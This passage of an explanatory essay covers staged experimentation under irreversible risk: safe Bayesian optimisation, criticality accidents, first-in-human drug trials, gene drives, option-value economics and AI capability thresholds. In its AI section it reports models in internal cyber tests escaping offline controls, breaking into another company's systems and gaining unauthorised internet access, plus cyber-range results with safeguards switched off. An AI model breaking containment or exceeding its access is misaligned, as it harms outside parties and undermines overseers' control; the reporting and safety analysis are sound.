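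Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs a starting setting that somebody already knows to be safe. It also needs a limit on steepness, the most that the score can change between two settings a given distance apart. Mathematicians call this limit a *Lipschitz constant*. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. From the measurements so far, calculate a range for each setting that very probably contains its true score.
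2. Mark a new setting as safe if its score would stay above the limit even in the worst case.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings.
4. Try whichever of these has the most uncertain score, and add the result to the measurements.

A safe setting shows that another one is safe if:

lowest plausible score − (steepness limit × distance) ≥ safety limit

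Suppose the score must stay above 5 and can change by at most 2 points per unit of distance. If the score at setting 4 is at least 9, it can fall to 5 only after 2 units, so everything up to setting 6 is safe. If a test at 6 finds a score of at least 8, the safe range extends another 1.5 units, to 7.5. If the score at 7.5 is at least 6, the range extends another half a unit, to 8. The steps shrink as the score approaches the limit, as they did with the fuel rods.

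Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, such as 99%, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and, in a limited number of trials, gets as close as the user wants to the best setting it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall. If settings 1 to 8 and 12 to 15 are safe but 9 to 11 are not, an algorithm that starts at 4 will never find the second safe group.

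They also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. An ordinary search algorithm soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt rarely did. These tests show that the method can work when the data fit its assumptions, but its guarantee holds only then.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when they fail. Engineers who use SafeOpt usually replace its exact formula for the ranges in step 1 with a rule of thumb, because the formula requires a measure of how smooth the unknown function is. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same artificial problem under each of three conditions:

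| How they calculated the ranges | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| A common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| The proper formula, with the wrong smoothness | 1,338 |
| The proper formula, with the right smoothness | 0 |

The runs with the wrong smoothness were supposed to fail at most 1% of the time but failed 13% of the time. One artificial problem cannot show how often real applications fail, but it shows that an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee can be quite dangerous when someone enters the wrong number.

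Fiedler and colleagues therefore designed a version that uses only the steepness limit and the largest possible measurement error to determine which settings are safe. Engineers can understand these quantities more easily than the abstract measure of smoothness. If both values are right, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, but engineers still have to know the steepness limit.

### When small steps are safe

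Reactor operators, doctors and SafeOpt's users all depend on four conditions:

| Condition | Chain reaction | Drug trial | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal appears before the harm | The neutron count rises | Milder or rarer side effects come before worse ones | The score falls towards the limit |
| The relation is smooth enough to extend | 1/M falls roughly in a line | Toxicity rises gradually with dose | The steepness limit holds |
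| A small step does little harm | Delayed neutrons slow the reaction | A few patients take each dose | No step goes below the limit |
| There is a way back | Drop the rods or drain the water | Stop the drug | Choose another setting |

The signal is weakest in drug trials, because doctors learn that a dose is too high only when it harms somebody. They accept this because treatable side effects in a few patients are a smaller harm than a dangerous dose given to many. An experiment whose first sign of trouble might be an epidemic would need an earlier signal.

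A relation can be too flat as well as too steep. If the score hardly changes near the safety limit, measurement errors can hide the point where it crosses the limit. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) gives an example in which that point can be arbitrarily hard to find.

The need for a way back to safety is easy to overlook because SafeOpt assumes one exists. Sui and colleagues consider only problems in which one trial does not affect the next. They mention earlier work on robots whose actions change their situation, where the algorithm may enter only situations from which it can recover. Sometimes no useful plan meets that requirement. For example, a research group that learns how to make something dangerous can stop its experiments but cannot unlearn what it found.

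### Where does the steepness limit come from?

The SafeOpt example assumed that the score could change by at most 2 points per unit. If the true limit is 4 points per unit, the score of 9 at setting 4 guarantees safety only up to setting 5. At setting 6, which the algorithm classified as safe, the score could be as low as 1.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that measuring the steepness first requires trials, and those trials must already be safe. Users can't simply assume a very high limit either. With a limit of 40 points per unit, the first safe step in the example would be a tenth of a unit, so if the nearest other setting is a whole unit away, the algorithm can never move. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that worst-case limits are typically so large that they prevent the safe range from growing.

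More recent methods have not removed the problem. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes a known steepness limit, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that finding one in practice is "not trivial". Some engineers do without the limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes small drones using only a statistical model of how similar settings behave, but the safety of each step depends on that model.

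Even a cleverer algorithm has to make some assumption. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that an algorithm that must stay safe can never try anything new if even perfect knowledge of the options already known to be safe would not show that any other option is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) concludes that, without further assumptions, a learner that has not tried an action can only guess whether it is catastrophic.

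People taking small steps still need some advance knowledge of the danger, but the problem is easier because they can proceed safely without knowing where the danger begins, as long as they know how suddenly it could arrive. Physicists can predict this for a chain reaction from well-tested laws and computer models. Doctors have animal tests and experience with related drugs, which are less reliable but much better than nothing.

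Biologists have no such limit for an altered virus. They also lack a good measure of distance, which SafeOpt requires to determine which options are similar. Two viruses that differ by one mutation are very close genetically, but one may spread far more easily than the other. Even if a laboratory adds mutations one at a time, any one of them could greatly change how contagious the virus is.

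## When do small steps give no warning?

Researchers can take small steps, measure after each one, and still get no warning of danger. The first deaths occurred in nuclear physics, where the method was developed.

### A way back that depends on one person

On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at Los Alamos, stacking metal blocks around a ball of plutonium. The blocks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one brought it closer to criticality. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), the neutron counters showed him that one more block would take the assembly past criticality. As he drew the block away, it slipped and fell onto the stack. He pushed it off at once, but he died of radiation sickness within a month.

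Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was holding two halves of a reflecting shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, a witness saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin threw the halves apart almost instantly. He had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died nine days later.

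Daghlian's measurements were correct, but neither he nor Slotin had a reliable way to reverse a step that went too far. A falling block or shell can push plutonium past the second threshold, where delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction and no one can remove the object by hand in time.

An earlier experiment had given a warning. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that the physicist Robert Wilson watched that experiment while the neutron counter was off. When the counter came back on, it lit up immediately, and Wilson judged that a few more cubes of material would have taken the stack past criticality. He complained furiously to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, but had to leave for the Trinity test site the next day and did not pursue the matter. He later thought that pursuing it might have saved both lives.

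The move to remote control after Slotin's death did not end such accidents, but distance meant that a mistake no longer had to be fatal. *Criticality Accidents*, a US Atomic Energy Commission summary, counts 25 of them, 14 during experiments. Twelve of the 25 happened behind heavy shielding or far from any staff, where the chance of injury was close to zero.

### When the animals were misleading

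On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men a new antibody called TGN1412 and two others a placebo. The German company TeGenero had designed the antibody to calm an overactive immune system by stimulating T cells.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight. The usual calculation from animal doses would have allowed a first human dose of about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, but the doctors gave 0.1, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Within hours, the six men who received it were in intensive care. All six had multi-organ failure but survived, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, a news report in the *BMJ*.

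British scientists later traced the difference to a group of T cells that carry the drug's target in people but not in the monkeys, so no dose given to a monkey could have produced the dangerous reaction in those cells. As with the Castle Bravo bomb, the test's planners had a safety margin, but their model left out the reaction that mattered, so even 1/500 of the misleading figure was not safe.

A different calculation would have raised the alarm. It estimates how many of the drug's targets a dose will occupy:

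share occupied = concentration / (concentration + K)

K is the concentration at which the drug occupies half its targets. The London dose was small in milligrams, but it produced a concentration about ten times K, so the drug would have occupied roughly 10/11, or 91%, of its targets. To keep the share below 10%, the doctors would have had to start with about a hundredth of that dose.

The doctors also dosed the volunteers too quickly to learn from the first one. They gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, but the symptoms took about an hour to appear. If they had waited a day after dosing the first man, the same drug at the same dose would probably have injured one person instead of six.

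The British medicines regulator found no error in how the company made the drug or how the doctors gave it. The government then appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the main one for novel, higher-risk drugs was to give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop. The group also thought patients might sometimes be more suitable than healthy volunteers for testing drugs that affect the immune system. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* adds that the group wanted more cautious dosing, more sharing of information and outside expertise for regulators. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency told developers of higher-risk drugs to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people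 and consider it when choosing the starting dose.

### Harm that builds up

Waiting a day between volunteers would not have prevented the next disaster. In 2015 the French company Biotrial began testing BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for Bial, a Portuguese drug maker. The drug blocks an enzyme involved in pain and anxiety. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and then four groups took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams a day for ten days. The national medicines agency, ANSM, received no reports of serious side effects from any of these doses, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.

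The fifth group took 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day, 10 January 2016, one man became ill and went to hospital. Staff gave the other five their next dose the following morning. The first man died a week later. The other five also went to hospital, according to Brennan (2016) in *ANSM Committee Delves Into Nitty-Gritty of Fatal French Phase I Trial*.

A single dose of 100 milligrams had been harmless, so 50 looked like a step backwards. But a drug that leaves the body slowly accumulates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of whatever is in the body remains a day later:

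| Schedule | Most in the body at any time |
|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 100 mg |
| 20 mg a day for 10 days | 130 mg |
| 50 mg a day for 5 days | 205 mg |

If the danger began at 150 milligrams, both earlier schedules would look safe, and the last would look safe until its fourth day.

The committee that ANSM appointed gave a similar explanation in its *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST)* (2016). It blamed the molecule itself, which affected more than its intended target. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the committee also blamed repeated doses far higher than needed to block the enzyme completely, and a probable gradual build-up in the brain.

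The excess doses also made the measurements less useful. Once the enzyme was fully blocked, measuring it would give the same result at 20 milligrams as at 50. The harm came from something the doctors weren't measuring.

The committee also criticised the size of the steps. The daily dose had doubled three times and then increased by a factor of 2.5, to 50 milligrams. Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes the committee as saying that the increases were too abrupt at the end, when common sense called for the opposite. Reactor operators who follow the halfway rule take their smallest steps at the end.

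Yet the trial had mostly followed the rules. Bernard Bégaud, who led the inquiry, told reporters that the rules seemed to have been respected even if common sense had not. Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) also quotes him as saying that the drug was weaker than one already on sale, and no better than several related drugs that companies had abandoned as ineffective. His first recommendation was to test a drug on volunteers only if it has some chance of being useful. This is a good rule for any staged experiment, because even a small risk is hard to justify if the final step will produce nothing useful.

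A separate government inquiry faulted how both companies handled the accident, and a minister told the Assemblée nationale that health agencies would have to inspect every authorised trial site before the end of the year. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency extended its guidance beyond the first dose. Developers now have to justify the highest dose they plan to give, set stopping rules in advance, and review the results so far before each dose increase, including in trials of repeated doses.

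### Gene drives

Doctors can stop giving a drug, but a *gene drive* can keep spreading through a wild population after its release. A gene drive is a genetic element that an organism passes to nearly all its offspring, instead of about half as with an ordinary copy of a gene, so it can spread even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. Biologists hope to use gene drives against malaria, by reducing the number of mosquitoes or making them unable to carry the parasite.

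In July 2014, Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues published *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, which warned that new gene-editing tools would make gene drives practical in many species. They had recognized the danger without building a gene drive, and they called for public discussion and safeguards before anyone used the tools to build one. Less than a year later, two biologists in California who had arrived at the idea independently reported building one in fruit flies, so keeping quiet would have gained little time. The warning was more useful, because researchers from both groups then joined others in recommending safeguards for laboratories.

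It is much harder to test one outdoors in small steps. In the simplest case, where copying is perfect, mating is random and carriers are as healthy as other animals, the share of genes without the drive is squared in every generation:

next share without the drive = (present share without the drive)²

A tiny release then ends up in nearly the same place as a larger one:

| Generation | Share with the drive after a 1% release | After a 0.1% release |
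|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 28% | 3% |
| 8 | 92% | 23% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Making a gene drive release ten times smaller delays the spread by three or four generations, which is a few months for mosquitoes. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay at about its starting frequency, whether that was 1% or 0.1%.

Real gene drives work less well than this, because carriers are often less healthy and populations evolve resistance. But in 2018 Esvelt and other scientists modelled imperfect gene drives and found that many would still spread into neighbouring populations, even if only a few animals moved between them. By then Esvelt had said publicly that suggesting self-spreading gene drives for conservation had been a mistake.

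*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (US National Academies, 2016) proposed studying gene drives in phases: preparation, laboratory research, controlled field trials, staged releases into the environment and continued monitoring. Researchers would move to the next phase only if the results justified it. The report found too little evidence to support any release at the time, but it supported laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

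The pathway resembles the one WHO recommended for genetically modified mosquitoes in 2014. That pathway suits mosquitoes that die out on their own, but with a self-sustaining gene drive, the first open trial might also be the full release. WHO's revised 2021 guidance addresses this problem and discusses isolated sites such as islands. Isolation helps, but it has to last year after year, and one boat carrying a few insects could end it.

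Researchers can also begin with something that cannot spread. In 2019 the research group Target Malaria released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso. The team could practise handling mosquitoes, tracking them and consulting residents, but it could not learn how a gene drive would behave in the wild. Researchers could learn more about that by testing a gene drive that spreads only above a certain share of the population. If that threshold were 30%, for example, a release that makes up 5% should fade away. Such designs let researchers start small and reverse the release. They are the better choice for a first trial, even though they need larger releases to spread and would protect a smaller area. Mirror bacteria would also copy themselves, but nobody has proposed a comparable version of them.

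### Capability thresholds in AI

AI companies also work in stages. They train a model, test what it can do, and are supposed to add precautions when it reaches a set level of ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, finds that companies' policies typically specify when and how often to test. They also commit the company to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the precautions are ready.

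OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. If a model reaches "High", the company must reduce the risks before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

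In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks had a weak route for models to find, but this one had none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give the results for three OpenAI models:

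| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some of the conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and it cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect public use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. But they had no internet access, login details or human help. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or better instructions.

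Sol came out in July, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September. So the result on this test went from never to always between models that appeared within a few months of each other. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

Part of the jump comes from the way the test is scored. A model succeeds only if it completes a long chain of steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it, gradual improvement at each step produces a sudden change in the result:

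| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real models can recover from some failures, but the general pattern is the same. Tests that give credit for partial success showed a more gradual rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, and that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. The AI Security Institute had counted steps on an earlier, easier network, and found that the best model in the spring completed an average of 22 out of 32 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

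Companies should track partial scores, such as the number of steps a model completes, because repeated failure at the full task reveals little about how close the model is to succeeding. Even twelve failures in twelve attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 22%, since a model with that rate would fail all twelve 5% of the time. But the harm can still jump suddenly when partial scores rise gradually. An intruder may get nothing from completing 31 of 32 steps, then take over the network with the last one.

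If an ability can go from absent to reliable between two models, testing only finished models cannot guarantee a warning. A company also has to test during training, or prepare the precautions for the next threshold before training starts. The safe interval between tests depends on how fast the ability can grow, the equivalent of SafeOpt's steepness limit, and nobody knows that for AI. OpenAI did get some warning in this case. In August, its early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It strengthened its precautions without waiting for proof, which is the right rule when the next step might be large.

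### A pause and a new set of gates

Testing a model can do harm. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of cyber abilities, models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

On 20 September, a research model again gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, automatic monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months.

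OpenAI's written argument that the training was safe depended on a false premise. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company said in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and that assumption was correct.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The review before staff use matters because, 日本時事新聞 reports, models at that stage can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI also says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

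Neither gate would have prevented the July and September incidents, because they happened during research, before any model reached a gate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, partly addresses this by arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind with a leading model. That would put a gate inside the research stage, when models have had the least safety training and their abilities are still changing. But the company would still be judging its own work. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

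## When is it worth waiting before exploring?

Delaying research that might do irreversible harm creates no new hazard, but it improves the decision only if people know more, or can protect themselves better, by the end of the delay. Collingridge expected a technology's effects to become clear in time, but the effects of an experiment may stay unknown if nobody runs it. Economists have studied the difference between learning by waiting and learning only by acting since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests and canyons.

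### The value of deciding later

A government can put off damming a canyon and still build the dam later, but it cannot undo the loss of the canyon. Two papers from 1974 worked out the consequences, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the totals. That method ignores what people may learn before they have to decide, so it favours building too early.

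The *irreversibility effect* is the extra reason to delay an irreversible step when information will arrive later. *Quasi-option value* is the value of staying able to use that information by waiting. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period model. In a version with invented numbers, going ahead with a research direction yields a benefit of 10 now. There is a 5% chance that the direction is harmful, in which case it later causes a loss of 1,000. If it is benign, it later yields another 100. Researchers who have gone ahead cannot escape the later result. Those who never go ahead gain and lose nothing.

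| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 + (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) | 55 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then go ahead only if it is benign | (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × 0) | 95 |

Somebody who ignores the prospect of learning compares 55 with 45 and goes ahead. Somebody who knows that the truth will arrive by itself compares 55 with 95 and waits. The quasi-option value is the difference that the information makes to waiting:

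95 − 45 = 50

This is also the expected loss that the information lets people avoid, 5% of 1,000, or 50. In this example, going ahead at once is worthwhile only if the immediate benefit is more than 50. A benefit of 10 is too small, but with a benefit of 60, going ahead now would be worth 105 and waiting would be a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann stress that quasi-option value is never a reason against waiting, but other considerations can outweigh it.

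Economists use the term differently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, favors measuring the gain over the best decision people could make without learning, which here is 95 − 55 = 40. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value is formally equivalent to the option value that financial economists use for investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if people wait, and the financial option value as the net value of waiting when they can learn. Both values lead to the same decision if people apply them correctly.

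The information does not have to be perfect. Imagine a study that never raises a false alarm but finds a real danger only 20% of the time. Waiting for it is worth exactly as much as going ahead now:

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000) = 55

A better study is worth waiting for, provided its results could change the decision. With these numbers, going ahead later makes sense whenever the chance of harm is below about 9%. A study that could move the estimate only from 5% to 2% or 8% would therefore be worth nothing, however careful it was. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) proves more generally that the effect disappears if all the possible news is good or all of it is bad.

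### Information that only exploring can provide

So far we have assumed that people learn the truth whether or not anyone goes ahead, which Fisher and Hanemann call *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, they learn it only by taking the risky step. For example, an oil company that waits won't learn whether there is oil under the seabed, because it has to drill to find out. In 1984 Myrick Freeman and, separately, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that dependent learning changes Arrow and Fisher's conclusion.

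If exploring is the only way to learn about the hazards, the option in the third row of the table is no longer available. Waiting is then worth 45 and going ahead is worth 55, so waiting loses 10.

A small trial may do better than either. If researchers explore at 1% of full scale, and both gains and harms shrink in proportion, they earn 0.1 now and risk a loss of 10 instead of 1,000. If the trial reveals the truth, they then go ahead in full only when the direction is benign:

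0.1 + (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 10) = 94.6

This is almost as good as learning the truth for free. But the harm from a self-copying organism or a published discovery may not shrink with the size of the trial. If any trial at all risks the whole loss, the sum is:

0.1 + (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45.1

The small trial is worse than going ahead in full, because it gives up 9.9 of the immediate benefit and removes none of the danger. This is also why real staged trials work for fuel rods but not for a self-spreading gene drive.

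The figure of 94.6 also assumes that a tiny trial reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of exploration depends on how much information each amount produces. If the chance of detecting a danger equals the size of the trial, a 1% trial usually reveals nothing and is worth only about 45.6. The best size is then 60%:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.95 × 100) − 0.05 × [(0.6 × 600) + (0.4 × 1,000)] = 63

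In the last bracket, a 60% trial of a harmful direction always does 60% of the harm and has a 60% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent the rest. A trial that looks cautious can therefore be too small to be useful, and making it large enough can mean doing most of the harm.

### Can a separate study answer the question?

Fisher and Hanemann accepted that learning can depend on development but thought this rarely mattered for the environment. People usually know what a development will produce and are less sure what they will lose. They can find out without developing anything, for example by sending biologists to study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses. A proposal to clear the forest may prompt the research, but the information comes from the research rather than the clearing.

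This is a good reply for forests, where studying the plants does not destroy them. With dangerous research, the separate study may have hazards of its own:

| Question | Separate source of information | Hazard of that source |
|---|---|---|
| Will a collider destroy the Earth? | Cosmic rays and old stars | None |
| Can engineered gut bacteria spread tumours? | A mouse virus in weakened bacteria | Small, in a secure laboratory |
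| Would the immune system miss a mirror bacterium? | Tests with non-living mirror molecules | Small at first, but larger as the parts approach a working cell |
| Can bird flu spread among mammals? | Samples from infected animals | Small, but they may never settle the question |
| Is a cipher weak? | A search for an attack | A successful search produces the attack |

The reply is therefore strongest when the question is how bad a known kind of danger would be or whether existing defences would stop it, and weakest when the question is whether anyone can make the dangerous thing at all.

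A somewhat hazardous study can still be worthwhile. If a study always reveals the truth, but has a 20% chance of causing the whole loss when the direction is harmful, waiting for it is worth:

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000) = 85

With these numbers, doing the study remains better than going ahead without it until that chance reaches 80%. Comparing the hazard of the study with the hazard of the step it informs is more useful than rejecting every study that carries some risk, which may leave the decision to guesswork.

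The OECD chapter also argues that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. A moratorium should therefore come with a research programme. The 2012 pause in bird flu research produced no substitute for the ferret experiments, but American officials used a later funding pause to commission a large risk study.

Delay can also help when nobody learns anything, because defenders can use the time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this by letting a dangerous technology become safe as people develop laws, vaccines or safety methods. In the worked example, if defenders could use the delay to cut the possible loss from 1,000 to 400, going ahead blind afterwards would be worth 95 − 20 = 75, compared with 55 now. This is the best argument for delay when people can learn only from the experiment itself. It applies only if someone is preparing for the danger,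 as a bank does when it replaces its cipher.

### When the prospect of learning justifies less caution

In the examples above, people mostly choose between doing everything and doing nothing. When they can choose how much to do, it is sometimes sensible to take less care today because they may learn more later.

Climate policy provides a simple illustration. Say there is a 50% chance that a country will need to cut its emissions by 10 units in total over two decades, and otherwise it need not cut them at all. The cost in each decade is the square of that decade's cut, so large sudden cuts are expensive. If the country will never learn which case is true and wants to be safe, its cheapest plan is to cut 5 units in each decade. But if it will learn the truth after the first decade, it should start with a cut of *x* that minimises the expected cost:

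x² + 0.5 × (10 − x)²

The answer is about 3.3 units. The country cuts less now because it can catch up if the news is bad. If it could cut no more than 5 units in the second decade, it could not catch up and would again have to cut 5 units at the start.

In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out a general condition for choices of this kind. In Graham-Tomasi's version, the irreversibility effect holds if the extra value of keeping a little more of the resource is higher on average when later beliefs are more spread out. Roughly, the flexibility has to be worth more than the benefits people give up to keep it. Alistair and David Ulph examined the condition for global warming in 1997. According to Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the Ulphs found that the effect depends on technical assumptions about how society values outcomes and how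 it learns.

Attitudes to risk matter too. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich analysed one standard family of preferences, leaving irreversibility aside. They showed that the prospect of better science justifies more caution today only if people are less averse to risk than someone who values every doubling of income equally. People more averse to risk than that benefit so much from being able to react later that they need less protection now.

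These results suggest that expecting to know more later is not automatically a reason for restraint. They apply less to the most dangerous research, because nobody can make up for an engineered pandemic the way a country can make up for slow emission cuts.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

Saphores and Carr describe two irreversibilities that affect when to cut emissions. Some pollution stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut early. But a company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait until it is sure it needs the equipment. Robert Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the harm from pollution can justify delaying such spending. In Saphores and Carr's model, the uncertainty is about how much pollution accumulates. There is no simple rule when that uncertainty is small, but when it is large enough, society should cut emissions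 immediately.

Failing to act can also destroy an option. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers a polluted lake whose trout may never return, even after the water is clean, because another fish has taken their place. The government can allow the pollution again if controlling it proves unnecessary, but it cannot bring back the trout if it waits too long, so quasi-option value favours action in this case.

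Waiting may also permanently lose most of the benefit of research that could prevent a disaster, as when a vaccine arrives too late for the epidemic it was meant for. In the worked example, if waiting halves the later benefit from 100 to 50, then waiting is worth only 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 even with perfect information, less than the 55 from going ahead now. A delay can also break up a skilled team, which is expensive to rebuild.

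Arrow and Fisher's government also controlled its canyon, but a laboratory does not control its rivals. If there is a 50% chance that another laboratory will take the same step during the delay, with the same benefits and dangers for the world, one laboratory's decision to wait is worth:

(0.5 × 95) + (0.5 × 55) = 75

That is still more than 55, so the chance that someone else will do the work anyway reduces the value of waiting but does not eliminate it. That chance is a stronger reason not to wait if the rival would be more careless, and a much weaker one if the rival would learn how to proceed from the first laboratory's work.

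### How fast should people adopt a risky technology?

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI and other technologies that could change the whole economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

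In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Every year without one is therefore good news. After *t* years, the chance that a disaster is still to come is:

(0.2 × e^(−t/20)) / (0.2 × e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up later. Under this plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth leads to slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. The future benefits also become so large that losing a few early years matters little compared with losing the future.

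These long delays depend on the assumption that people learn about the disaster at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. They also suggest studying what happens when early adoption helps people learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model where the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. Suppose that in each period full use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 10. A planner who will never learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. But if using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the planner can then withdraw it, adoption is worthwhile up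 to a chance of about 18%.

Gans compares a planner who can learn with one who cannot. An optimist here is somebody who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is somebody who would not:

| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may start sooner |
| From laboratory research | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

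Gans is right that the source of the information can reverse the recommendation. But his model assumes that limited adoption does only limited harm, so the advice to pessimists would be dangerous if the first use could cause the whole loss.

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning, from expanding a technology and from the passage of time. The two can interact, since some side effects appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. Going slowly then has option value, because people who have expanded the technology less will have less to regret if they learn bad news.

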